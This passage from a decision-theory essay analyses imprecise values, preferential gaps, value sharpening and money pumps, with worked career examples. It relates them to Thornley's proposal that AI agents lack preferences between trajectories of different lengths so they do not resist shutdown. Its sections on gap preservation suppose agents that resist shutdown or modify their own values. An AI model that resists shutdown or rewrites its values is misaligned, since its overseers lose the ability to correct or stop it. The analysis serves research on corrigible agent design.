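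The result changes if the value set contains every mixture of u1 and u2. A and B are worth the same when the weight on u1 is 9/19, so keeping the imprecise values ties with both sharpenings at that weight. E-admissibility therefore permits keeping them, and Levi's rule selects this option because it has the best worst case.

This tie would hold even if the coin were biased, since every lottery over A and B has the same value at that weight. But keeping is tied for best only at that weight. If it were worth even 0.1 points less under both functions, it would not be E-admissible, and Levi's rule would again select sharpening to u1.

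The table below also covers replacing the value set with u3, which ranks A- first, then A, A+ and B. In the last column, the later menu is A and A-, so an agent that keeps its values chooses A, and one with u3 chooses A-, which every function in the original set ranks below A.

| Rule | Keeping or sharpening to u1 | Keeping or sharpening to u1 or u2 | Keeping or replacement by u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
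| Maximality | Both | All three | Keeping |
| E-admissibility with {u1, u2} | Both | Either sharpening | Keeping |
| E-admissibility with all mixtures | Both | All three | Keeping |
| Levi's rule with {u1, u2} | Keeping | Sharpening to u1 | Keeping |
| Levi's rule with all mixtures | Keeping | Keeping | Keeping |
| Worst-case test on the whole menu | Keeping | Keeping | Keeping |
| Veto rule | Keeping | Keeping | Keeping |

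Every rule forbids the replacement, but only because of the options the agent will have next. If the later menu is A and B, an agent with u3 will choose A, so the replacement has the same effect as sharpening to u1. If the later menu is A, A- and B, an agent with u3 will choose A-, which is worth 9 under u1 and 0 under u2. An agent that keeps its values will not choose A-, and if it tosses a coin between A and B, its choice has an expected value of 5 under u1 and 5.5 under u2. The replacement is then better than keeping under u1, because it makes the agent choose law for certain, so maximality would permit it if keeping were the only alternative. If the agent could also sharpen to u1, it would get A for certain, which is unanimously better than A-, and every rule would again forbid the replacement.

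The worst-case results also depend on how we compare the scales of the two functions. On Levi's scale from 0 to 1, keeping is worth 0.5 under both, and each sharpening is worth 1 under one and 0 under the other. The worst-case test still selects keeping, but Levi's rule without mixtures no longer favors u1 over u2, and it permits either sharpening.

Not every agent would toss a coin later. An agent that will apply Levi's rule to A and B, on the original scales, expects to choose A whether it keeps its values or sharpens them to u1, so it does not matter which it does. An agent that will apply the veto rule later expects to stay in whatever career it already has. A musician who uses the veto rule will refuse to sharpen to u1, since that would mean giving up music for law. For a lawyer who uses it, sharpening to u1 makes no difference to the choice. The rows for Levi's rule and the veto rule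 therefore describe an agent that uses the rule to respond to the offer but leaves the later choice to chance.

### A preferential gap about sharpening

An agent with no preference between keeping its values and sharpening to u1 might be indifferent or might have a preferential gap. We can check by making the offer slightly better and slightly worse, since either change would give an indifferent agent a preference. With a bonus of 0.5 under both functions, sharpening is worth 10.5 and 1.5, while keeping is worth 5 and 5.5, so the agent still has no preference. With a penalty of 0.5 instead, sharpening is worth 9.5 and 0.5, and the agent still has no preference. It therefore has a gap. Sharpening is better under both functions only with a bonus above 4.5, and keeping is better under both only with a penalty above 5.

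The agent is truly indifferent only when both paths lead to the same later choice, or the same lottery over later choices. If the later menu is A and A-, the agent will choose A whether it keeps both functions or sharpens, so a bonus of 0.5 is enough to decide between keeping and sharpening. An agent facing A and B might instead toss a coin today to decide whether to sharpen to u1 or u2. Each career then has a 50% chance, as it would if the agent kept both functions and tossed the coin later.

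This distinction matters to a designer who wants an agent to keep its value set. If the agent were indifferent, a tiny penalty for self-modification would deter it. Because it has a gap, maximality permits it to sacrifice up to 5 points for a sharpening.

Thornley proposes a principle that would forbid many of these payments. According to *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. In his example, an ice cream shop uses a wheel to decide which flavor a customer gets for free. A customer with no preference between any of the flavors won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley thinks this holds whether the customer's preferences are complete or incomplete.

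Suppose a sharpening costs one point under both functions and makes the agent 99% likely to choose law and 1% likely to choose music. It is worth 8.9 under u1 and 0.09 under u2, while keeping its current values is worth 5 and 5.5, so an agent with the value set {u1, u2} has no preference between the two. Under Thornley's principle, it should prefer keeping its current values, because the sharpening makes both careers worse and otherwise only shifts probability between them. The agent therefore violates the principle.

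Thornley argues that it would be strange to let the wheel decide when one could choose a flavor directly, yet pay to bias the wheel when one could not. He also argues that training will discourage AI agents from spending a user's money to change the odds between outcomes the user doesn't rank. Both arguments are more convincing for flavors and cups of coffee than for careers. A person who takes u1 seriously thinks the right career is worth ten points more than the wrong one, and might reasonably give up one point to make the right career more likely, even if they would also be willing to let a coin decide.

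Even if the principle is correct, it applies only when the agent must give something up to make the change and every outcome has a nonzero probability both with and without the change. It therefore doesn't apply to a sharpening that requires no sacrifice.

### Sharpenings with unpredictable results

The argument that a complete sharpening is never unanimously worse than keeping assumes that the agent knows which function it will end up with. Suppose instead that a coin toss will decide between u1 and u2, and that the later menu contains A, B and D, the orchestra post worth 6 under both functions. The agent will choose A if the toss selects u1 and B if it selects u2. Accepting this random sharpening is therefore worth 5 under u1 and 5.5 under u2. Keeping and then taking D is worth 6 under both, so the sharpening is unanimously worse.

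This sharpening might lead the agent to choose either A or B later, and both are permissible under its original values. The agent goes wrong only in accepting the random change when it could have had D. It can object to the lottery over its later selves, but not to any one of them, since each would choose well by one of the original functions.

Keeping both functions can be better than sharpening at random even if the agent doesn't plan to take D. Maximality permits all three careers, and choosing among them at random would be worth about 5.33 under u1 and 5.67 under u2, which is better than the random sharpening under both functions. But if the agent used E-admissibility with only u1 and u2 in its set, it could not take D, and keeping both functions might lead to the same coin toss between A and B.

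An agent can also create such a lottery itself. Suppose it is offered both sharpenings and knows that it would take D if it kept both functions. Maximality permits each sharpening, because each is best under one function. But if the agent tosses a coin to decide which one to accept, the result is worse under both functions than keeping them both. Maximality compares the options on the menu, so it forbids the coin toss if the toss is itself an option, but otherwise it doesn't assess how the agent picks among permissible options.

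Randomness can also make a sharpening unanimously better than keeping the current values. Suppose the agent already has C, the orchestra post worth 4 under both functions, and will apply the veto rule when it later receives offers of A and B. If it keeps its values, it will turn both offers down, as before. If it accepts the random sharpening, it will end up with A or B with equal probability, which has an expected value of 5 under one function and 5.5 under the other. So the veto rule permits the random sharpening, although it forbids sharpening to u1 or to u2 when the agent knows which it will get. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the more general claim that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

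A partial sharpening, which leaves more than one function in the set, can be worse than keeping the original set according to every function in that set. This can happen even when the agent knows exactly which functions will remain. Suppose the value set is {u1, m, u2}, where m is the average of u1 and u2, the agent uses E-admissibility, and the later menu is again A, B and D. If the agent keeps all three functions, it may take D, which is best under m and worth 6 under all three. If it drops m, D is no longer best under any function in its set, so it must choose A or B. Choosing between them by coin toss is worth 5 under u1, 5.25 under m and 5.5 under u2.

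Since dropping m leaves the agent's preferences as they were, the same sharpening makes no difference under maximality.

A complete sharpening to u guarantees a later choice that is best under u. After a partial sharpening, the agent may still have conflicting functions, and if it resolves the conflict by chance, the resulting lottery might not be best under any of them. But if the agent will make one later choice and can predict that it will be A, for instance, the partial sharpening is not unanimously worse than keeping, because no option on the menu beats A under u1.

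### Whether such agents have a reason to keep their gaps

Thornley wants AI agents to have preferential gaps for the sake of safety. Many goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it could pursue them better if it kept operating. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making more money to making less over the same period, but it would have no preference between a short life and a long one. If it later acquired preferences between lives of different lengths, it might begin to care about when it is shut down.

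In 2023 Thornley conceded that considerations of goal preservation give us no reason to think that agents with preferential gaps will preserve them, and called this a serious limitation of his proposal. The usual argument for goal preservation is that an agent that prefers x to y has a reason not to reverse that preference, because it would then choose y when it could have x. This argument does not apply to an agent that has a gap between x and y and comes to prefer x, because it will then choose x, which was not worse than y by its earlier preferences.

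His reasoning is correct about the later choice, at least under maximality and E-admissibility, because any option a sharpened agent may choose was already permissible before it sharpened. But his conclusion is too strong if it covers every way of completing preferences. An agent facing A, B and D has a reason to refuse a random sharpening, because keeping its present values and taking D would be unanimously better. That reason comes from its present values, as it does for the chess robot. It does not apply to a complete sharpening whose result the agent can predict.

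Thornley also mentioned a contrary argument by Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University. By Thornley's account, Williamson argues that agents with preferential gaps will often prefer to keep them, because turning a gap into a preference leads them to choose between other options in ways that look bad from their current perspective. Thornley said a quick version of the argument had not convinced him, but he had not yet read the longer one.

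Closing one gap affects other choices. Suppose an agent's value set contains all mixtures of u1 and u2. To prefer law to music, it must drop every mixture that gives u1 a weight of 9/19 or less. Suppose it must also choose between a flat near the courts, worth 6 under u1 and 0 under u2, and a flat near the concert hall, worth 0 under u1 and 5 under u2. Before the change it had no preference between the flats. Afterwards it must prefer the flat near the courts, because that flat is better whenever the weight on u1 is more than 5/11, and every remaining mixture gives u1 a weight above 9/19, which is larger than 5/11.

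The choice of flat looks bad under u2 but is not worse under every function, so maximality and E-admissibility do not count it against the sharpening. The veto rule and the worst-case test can, because they consider how bad the change is under a single function. Williamson's conclusion is therefore easiest to defend for agents that use one of these last two rules. It is also right about an agent that brings in a new function, such as u3, since a replacement can lead to choices that are bad under every original function.

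In 2023 Thornley also considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences as an end in itself, but said he would not want to rely on this. In the career example, keeping its values would be unanimously better than sharpening to u1 only if the agent counted the loss of its current preferences as more than 5 points under u1. A mild attachment would not close the gap between keeping and sharpening. The required attachment also grows with the stakes, because an agent that cares ten times as much about its career under u1 gains ten times as much under u1 from the sharpening.

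In his 2025 paper, Thornley argues that incomplete preferences are maintainable, responding to the worry that agents will complete their preferences in advance to protect themselves from money pumps. He says an agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, so money pumps do not give it a reason to complete its preferences. Even if he is right, lacking a reason to sharpen does not give the agent a reason to refuse. When an agent of Thornley's kind has no preference between keeping its current preferences and accepting a free sharpening, his definition implies that it will choose between them stochastically, so it will sometimes accept.

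## Sequences of choices and the money-pump argument

A series of choices can go badly even if no single choice looks like a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem. The preferential gaps of an agent with imprecise values can create such problems, and some decision theorists conclude that gaps are irrational. If they are right, the agent has a reason to sharpen its values that does not show up when we consider its choices one at a time.

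Some AI researchers draw a similar conclusion about capable artificial agents. They argue that an agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley summarizes and rejects this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. Money pumps are the main test of whether he is right about agents with gaps.

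### The souring pump and the sweetening pump

Suppose the person in the career example has the legal career A, worth 10 under u1 and 1 under u2. They can keep A or swap it for the musical career B, worth 0 and 10. If they swap, they can then keep B or swap it for A-, worth 9 and 0. Maximality permits both swaps because there is a gap between A and B and another between B and A-. The person can end up with A-, although they could have kept A, which is unanimously better. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), calls this the single-souring money pump.

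This money pump would not work on someone indifferent between A and B. If B were exactly as good as A, B would be better than A-, so they would refuse to swap B for A-.

Suppose the pump is repeated, and each round takes another point off the legal career under both functions. After ten rounds the career is worth 0 under u1 and -9 under u2. An eleventh round would fail, because B would be better under both functions than the law job on offer. The person can lose up to ten points under each function, and a wider gap would allow a larger loss.

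In the sweetening pump, the person also starts with A and can swap it for B. If they swap, they can then exchange B for A+, which is worth 11 and 2. Someone who keeps A never gets that offer. Maximality, applied to the choice between A and B alone, permits keeping A, so the person can miss A+ even though it is unanimously better than A.

An agent without any gaps can make this mistake too. An agent whose only utility function is u1, and who does not expect the later offer, will also keep A, because A is worth ten points more than B. The sweetening pump is therefore evidence against gaps only if the agent knows about the later offer.

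### Forced and permitted losses

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step toward the loss, and non-forcing if they merely permit some of those steps. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Gaps in a value set cannot produce a forcing pump. If the agent must make every swap in a sequence, each new option has higher expected utility than the last under every function in the set, so the agent ends with something unanimously better than what it started with. Both pumps in the career example work only because the person may choose either option when there is a gap between them. Adam Elga's pair of bets is non-forcing for the same reason. Accepting both bets would guarantee a profit, but an agent may turn them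 down one after the other.

A decision rule can nevertheless require a loss that the agent's preferences only permit. Thornley made this point about the veto rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. Under that rule, the person never swaps A for B, because B is worse under u1. This protects them from the souring pump but prevents them from getting A+ in the sweetening pump.

Looking ahead does not help the person who follows the veto rule. They know that if they had B they would refuse A+, because A+ is worth eight points less than B under u2. They therefore expect the swap to leave them with B, so under the rule they keep A.

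A person who follows Levi's rule also keeps A if they consider only the current offer, because the worst case of A is 1 and the worst case of B is 0. If they look ahead, they do better, because they know that after the swap they would choose A+, whose worst case is 2, over B.

| Rule, applied to one offer at a time | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | May end with A- | May miss A+ |
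| E-admissibility | May end with A- | May miss A+ |
| Levi's rule, on the original scales | Keeps A | Must miss A+ |
| Veto rule | Keeps A | Must miss A+ |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways for an agent to take future choices into account. These ways can give different results even for agents with the same preferences.

A naive agent considers all the available plans, chooses an acceptable one, and starts to carry it out. At the next step it considers the remaining plans afresh. In the sweetening pump, the plans lead to A, B or A+, and maximality excludes A because A+ is unanimously better. The agent therefore swaps A for B, and then either keeps B or takes A+.

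The souring pump still works against a naive agent that uses maximality. At the start, the agent can see that A- is worse than A, so it might choose the plan that leads to B. After it swaps A for B, A is no longer available, so maximality permits both B and A-.

The agent's standards have shifted between the two steps. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives a test for such shifts. A way of choosing among plans is dynamically consistent if, at every later point, the acceptable plans are exactly those that were acceptable at the start and are still available. In the souring pump, the only initially acceptable plan still available after the swap leads to B, but maximality also accepts the plan that leads to A-.

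A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backward from them. This method, backward induction, requires a prediction at every later step, but a gap between two options gives the agent no basis for predicting which it will choose. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995 that the agent split the problem into parts, assume a different later choice in each, and compare the solutions. In the souring pump, the agent first supposes that it would keep B, in which case both A and B are acceptable. It then supposes that it would take A-, in which case it should keep A. The solutions are A and B, so the agent avoids A-.

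This works only if an agent that plans to keep B does keep it. Rabinowicz's agents follow a plan unless they have "a positive reason for deviation", and a gap between B and A- is not such a reason. If the agent instead expects to toss a coin between B and A-, it values the swap at 4.5 under u1 and 5 under u2. That is not unanimously worse than A, so maximality permits the swap, and half the time the agent ends up with A-. Tossing the coin between A and B would have been worth more under both u1 and u2, at 5 and 5.5 respectively.

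A resolute agent picks its favourite plan and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later step. Edward McClennen developed this idea in a 1990 book. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) illustrates it with an agent who dislikes bets with unknown odds. The agent plans to bet on one colour if a coin lands heads and on another if it lands tails. Once the coin lands, the agent has to accept the planned bet, even though it would now prefer to bet on a third colour because it dislikes unknown odds.

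In the souring pump, a resolute agent that plans to end with B keeps B. This requires much less resolve than the bet, because the agent does not prefer A- to B.

### Giving up Completeness or Independence

In a 1988 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld compared two ways of relaxing expected utility theory. An agent can give up ordering, the combination of Completeness and Transitivity, while keeping Independence, as Levi's theory does, or it can keep ordering and give up Independence, as several theories designed to fit people's actual choices do. Seidenfeld argued that only agents who give up Independence become incoherent when they make choices in sequence.

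A simplified example shows why the two cases differ. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern violates Independence, because the second pair is the first pair with each chance of winning divided by four.

Suppose someone with these preferences has a 25% chance of getting to choose between the certain $3,000 and the gamble. Before they learn whether they will get to choose, they prefer the plan of gambling, but if they do get to choose, they will take the $3,000. A sophisticated person foresees this and might pay a dollar to commit to the gamble in advance. They would then be a dollar worse off, whatever happened, than if they had carried out the plan to gamble without paying. A strict preference led them to take each step, so the pump is forcing.

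This reversal cannot happen to an agent with a value set. If the agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between X and Y, then under each function u,

EU(plan to take X) − EU(plan to take Y) = 0.25 × (EU(X) − EU(Y)).

If X is unanimously better when the agent reaches the choice, then the plan to take X was already unanimously better at the start. So the agent never has to pay to stop its later self from acting on a strict preference. But it can still reach a choice where a gap in its preferences permits an option that its earlier plan ruled out, as in the souring pump.

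A resolute person who violates Independence can also avoid the loss by going through with the gamble, but they have to turn down $3,000 that they now strictly prefer to the gamble. The person with B only has to turn down A-, which they do not prefer to B.

Some philosophers would rather give up Independence than accept what it implies for agents with gaps. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, Independence conflicts with a principle he calls Negative Dominance. Roughly, under this principle an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Mira's preference for the coin flip between two trades violates it, because she prefers neither trade to keeping her marbles and matchsticks. Lederman sees his results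 as a reason to look for a theory that keeps gaps and Negative Dominance but drops Independence. Agents who followed such a theory could lose the protection that Independence gives, since their strict preferences between plans might change as chance events occurred.

### Rules that protect agents with gaps

Thornley proposes that an agent can avoid the souring pump by never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. The person who gave up A for B may keep B but not then take A-. Thornley argues that an agent can follow this policy without changing its preferences or acting against them.

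The policy concerns options the agent turned down earlier, so it is less clear how it applies to the sweetening pump. When the person keeps A, no one has yet offered them A+. The policy protects them only if refusing the swap that leads to A+ counts as turning A+ down.

In his comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes a rule that covers both pumps. He calls it Caprice, after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. Under Thornley's version, the agent should not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end with something at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. This amounts to applying the stricter version of maximality to whole sequences. In the souring pump, Caprice excludes the sequence that ends with A-, and in the sweetening pump it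 excludes keeping A.

Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) builds on Bradley's choice rule for agents whose preferences may be intransitive. Bradley illustrates his rule with a teacher who ranks students by interval scores.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' intervals overlap in a subject, the teacher regards them as on a par in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English intervals overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better in one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their intervals overlap in both.

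If the teacher must choose one of the three, maximality permits either Ann or Carol. Strong Maximality excludes Bob because Ann ranks above him, then excludes Carol because she ranks equally with Bob. Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suzumura consistency rules out cycles in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Preferences that come from a value set are always Suzumura consistent.

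DSM applies this rule to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is permissible at a given point if

(a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
(b) no plan available earlier was strictly better than it.

In the sweetening pump, condition (a) rules out keeping A, because the plan that leads to A+ is better. In the souring pump, someone who has swapped A for B can either keep B or end up with A-, and both options satisfy (a). Condition (b) rules out A-, because it is worse than the A they started with, so they must keep B.

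### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives six results about sequences of choices. In the table, "certainty" means that the agent knows which choices it will face and what each will lead to, with no chance events in between.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step at a time, with Strong Maximality | Certainty, Suzumura consistency | No forcing pump works |
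| 2 | Naively, with DSM | Certainty | Plans are acceptable later exactly if they were acceptable earlier |
| 3 | Naively, with DSM | Chance events, with the three assumptions below | Same as Proposition 2 |
| 4 | By backward induction with splitting, using Strong Maximality | Suzumura consistency | The agent can miss a sure gain |
| 5 | By backward induction with splitting, using DSM | Certainty, Suzumura consistency | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
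| 6 | By backward induction, using DSM | Chance events, with only the first two assumptions below | Same as Proposition 2 |

Proposition 2 means that a naive agent using DSM never has to abandon a plan it found acceptable, and never switches to one it would have rejected earlier. It can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. The agent therefore avoids both pumps, even though it reconsiders its plans at every step.

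Proposition 3 extends this result to chance events under three assumptions. Under Material Planning, a plan's value is the probability-weighted value of what it prescribes in each contingency. Under Preference Stability, the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the sequence. Under Plan-Independent Probabilities, the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

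The last assumption fails if someone predicts the agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction. For example, a predictor might put a large sum in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave a smaller sum in another box. Petersen notes that agents with complete preferences who choose naively have the same difficulty in such cases. According to Proposition 6, the assumption is unnecessary for a sophisticated agent that uses DSM.

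Petersen does not simply combine Strong Maximality with backward induction, for the reason given in Proposition 4. Backward induction compares only the options that survive to each step, and Strong Maximality can give a different answer when applied to the full menu. Suppose the teacher awards a prize in two stages, first deciding whether to give it to Carol and, if not, choosing between Ann and Bob. Working backward, the teacher sees that Ann would win the later stage. Ann and Carol are unranked, so the teacher may give the prize to Carol. But Strong Maximality excludes Carol when the teacher considers all three students together. DSM also excludes Carol, because it compares whole plans.

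How serious this failure is depends on one's view of Strong Maximality. The teacher does not rank anyone above Carol, so the prize goes to the wrong student only if the teacher should treat Carol the same way as Bob. This case cannot arise for an agent with a value set, because its preferences are transitive. Under certainty, splitting also works for such an agent if it ends by comparing the solutions from all the parts. Every maximal outcome survives the earlier comparisons, so the final comparison eliminates any worse outcome that also survived them.

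Petersen considers the result for resolute agents too obvious to need a formal proof, since such agents never carry out a plan that was worse than another available at the start.

Preference Stability is the most important restriction for an agent that might sharpen its values. The results apply only to an agent that keeps the same value set throughout, so they do not cover one that accepts a sharpening between choices. Petersen also finds that when agents do not know what choices they will face, DSM can remove some of their gaps in practice, though never all of them.

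### Whether a permitted loss counts against gaps

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that money pumps show Completeness, Transitivity and Independence to be requirements of rationality. If gaps are rational, then someone who knows the whole sequence may rationally swap A for B and then rationally swap B for A-, even though they could have kept A. Gustafsson thinks that rational preferences could not permit this, so he does not need to claim that gaps force anyone into a loss.

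His argument depends on decision-tree separability, his name for the principle that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options the agent can still reach. This principle makes A- permissible after the swap, because no option still available is better.

*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a 1988 paper by Peter Hammond, assumes that what an agent may do at a choice point does not depend on how the agent got there. It also assumes that if two sequences of choices make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both.

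Together, these premises rule out the gaps in the career example. Someone choosing directly from A, B and A- may take A or B, but not A-. The souring pump offers the same three outcomes, so it must also be acceptable to end up with B there, and never acceptable to end up with A-. But someone who has swapped A for B then chooses between B and A-, and if their past does not matter, the gap permits them to take A-. To keep the gaps, we have to reject one of the premises. A naive agent using maximality violates the premise about consequences, and an agent using DSM violates the premise about the past.

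Giving up the premise about the past has a drawback. Suppose two musicians have the same value set, and both are offered A-. One gave up A last year, and the other never had the chance to take it. DSM permits only the second musician to accept. Their values and remaining options are identical, so it is hard to see why an option that neither can now have should matter. Refusing A- because one gave up A last year resembles finishing a bad meal because one has already paid for it.

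Petersen replies that the past only breaks ties, because condition (b) applies only when several plans are already acceptable on the agent's current values. DSM therefore never requires the agent to choose something it disprefers. The diner who finishes the meal gives up a more pleasant evening, but the musician who refuses A- still has a career that is not worse than the alternative. An agent with a gap needs some way to settle the choice, and a rule that prevents losses is at least as good as tossing a coin.

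This reply shows that an agent with gaps can protect itself, but it does not fully answer Gustafsson. His objection is that the loss is permissible, and it would remain permissible if the agent were merely allowed to use the past to break ties. To answer him, a defender of gaps has to say that rationality requires something like DSM, or that a series of individually rational choices can be irrational as a whole. Either position seems more plausible than the claim that anyone who cannot rank two careers is irrational. A capable AI agent with gaps could still avoid losing resources to money pumps by adopting DSM, even if rationality does not require it.

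Seamus Bradley defends gaps with a related idea in *Pick the sugar*. He describes someone who cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari and faces a sequence of choices between them. He argues that this person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, but that preference and rational permission are then related in a subtler way than philosophers usually assume. This supports the view that a gap between B and A- does not by itself make both permissible in every situation.

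Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025) argues against precise Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent's beliefs should be represented by a single probability function, and links to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The case for precise beliefs also relies partly on the threat of sure loss, so a defence that works for imprecise values may help with imprecise beliefs. Petersen has since returned to the subject in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, incomplete preferences can conflict with dynamic consistency even in everyday decisions where the agent's preferences do not change. The paper looks for the most permissive choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

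*Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, develops a rational analysis of how people should choose when their preferences do not determine a choice. It uses this analysis to explain several well-known patterns of behaviour that look like mistakes if one assumes complete preferences.

After swapping A for B, an agent that relies on DSM to avoid A- must remember which options it has given up, and one that relies on resolute choice must remember its plan. A musician who has forgotten that A was ever available cannot tell that A- would be a loss. They could avoid the pump by using the veto rule, which depends only on what they have now, but they would then miss A+ in the sweetening pump.

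## Sharpenings offered between choices

Petersen's results do not cover an agent that sharpens its values between two choices. Maximality and E-admissibility permit an agent to accept a known complete sharpening when it considers that offer alone. But a series of permissible sharpenings and trades might leave the agent worse off by its own values.

Suppose a recruiter offers the person in the legal career the two swaps from the souring pump, first A for B and then, if they accept, B for A-. The recruiter can also offer sharpenings.

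### Three orders of events

If the person sharpens before trading, they lose nothing. With u1 alone they refuse B and keep A, and with u2 alone they take B and then refuse A-. More generally, an agent that has one function u and foresees every offer can plan to reach the available option with the highest expected utility under u, and no other available option is unanimously better.

Suppose instead that the person swaps A for B while they still have both functions, as maximality permits, and the recruiter then offers a sharpening to u1. If they accept, they must later choose A-, which is worth 9 under u1 and 0 under u2, because B is worth 0 under u1. If they keep both functions and later toss a coin between B and A-, the expected result is worth 4.5 under u1 and 5 under u2. Sharpening is better under u1 and worse under u2, so maximality permits it. But the person then ends up one point worse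 off under both functions than if they had kept A.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a known complete sharpening is never unanimously worse than keeping, because that result compares only outcomes the agent can still reach, and the person had already given up A. Petersen's DSM does not solve the problem either. After the sharpening, it excludes keeping B because A- is now better than B, and it excludes A- because A was better than A-, so it permits neither.

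In this order of events, the person could have refused the first swap. But a recruiter who can also restore the old value set can make every trade compulsory. The person sharpens to u2 and must swap A for B. The recruiter then restores u1 to the value set and offers a sharpening to u1. Once the person accepts, they must swap B for A-.

| Order of events | Swapping A for B | Swapping B for A- | Final career |
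|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen to u1, then trade | Must refuse | No offer | A |
| Sharpen to u2, then trade | Must accept | Must refuse | B |
| Swap A for B, then sharpen to u1 | May accept | Must accept | A- |
| Sharpen to u2, swap, restore, sharpen to u1 | Must accept | Must accept | A- |

Restoring also lets the recruiter repeat the process. Suppose every swap carries a fee of one point under both functions, and the recruiter sharpens the person to u2 whenever they hold the legal career and to u1 whenever they hold the musical one. Each swap gains at least 8 points under the function the person has at the time, so they must accept it. After ten swaps they are back in law, which is worth 0 under u1 and -9 under u2 after the fees, and the process can continue.

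However, the recruiter may have trouble getting the person to accept the restoration. For someone who has only u2, bringing back u1 is a replacement rather than a sharpening, so willingness to accept sharpenings doesn't commit them to accepting it. If they know that A- is coming, they will refuse, because keeping u2 guarantees B. The recruiter must therefore restore u1 without their consent or hide the later offer.

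### What the agent has to foresee

If the person knows from the start that swapping A for B will end in A-, the swap amounts to choosing A- over A, and every rule forbids it. But to know this, they need to know both what the recruiter will offer and how they themselves will respond.

Suppose they expect to toss a coin to decide whether to sharpen to u1 and, if they keep both functions, another to decide whether to take A-. Swapping then gives them A- with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which is worth 6.75 under u1 and 2.5 under u2. This is worse than A under u1 but better under u2, so maximality permits the swap even though they know about every offer. They would have done better under both functions by choosing A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 at the start, which is worth 7.5 under u1 and 3.25 under u2.

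Whether sharpenings can hurt an agent depends on whether it trades before it sharpens, whether someone can restore its old values, and whether it can foresee the offers and how it will respond.

### Narrowing by past choices

An agent that cannot foresee all this can still protect itself by considering what it has given up. After swapping A for B, it can accept a sharpening only if every remaining utility function gives B at least as much expected utility as A. In the example, this rule permits sharpening to u2 but not to u1.

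An agent that sharpens under this restriction will never trade B for A-. Let u be any function that remains. Then

EU(B) ≥ EU(A) under u, because of the restriction, and

EU(A) > EU(A-) under u, because A is unanimously better than A-.

So EU(B) > EU(A-) under every remaining function, and every rule forbids the trade. The same proof covers any other option that is unanimously worse than A. After a single permissible swap, the restriction always leaves at least one possible sharpening, because the swap was permissible only if some function ranked B at least as high as A.

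After several trades, the agent should compare its current option with everything it has given up. This comparison can rule out every sharpening. Suppose the person swaps A for B and then B for C, the orchestra post, which is worth 4 under both functions. Maximality permits each swap, but no function ranks C at least as high as both A and B, so the person has to keep both functions.

The restriction must also work if the recruiter restores u1 after the person has swapped A for B. The person must then remember having given up A in order to refuse the next sharpening. The restriction applies only to sharpenings. Someone who never sharpens still has a gap between B and A-, and needs something like DSM or Caprice to avoid the ordinary souring pump.

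A stronger version protects against both. The agent drops u1 as soon as it swaps A for B, without waiting to be offered a sharpening, and from then on it ranks B above A-. But if it made the swap only to reach A+, dropping u1 would make it refuse A+ when offered it. So it should drop only the functions under which the swap was a mistake, given what it expected to follow.

### Elga's two bets

Philosophers have debated this kind of narrowing mainly in the case of beliefs. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has one precise probability function. He describes two bets on, for example, whether it will rain tomorrow. The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The agent knows it will be offered the dry bet and, immediately afterwards, the rain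 bet. It cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will not change its opinion about rain between the offers.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. If p is the probability of rain, the bets have these expected values:

dry bet = 15 − 25p

rain bet = 25p − 10

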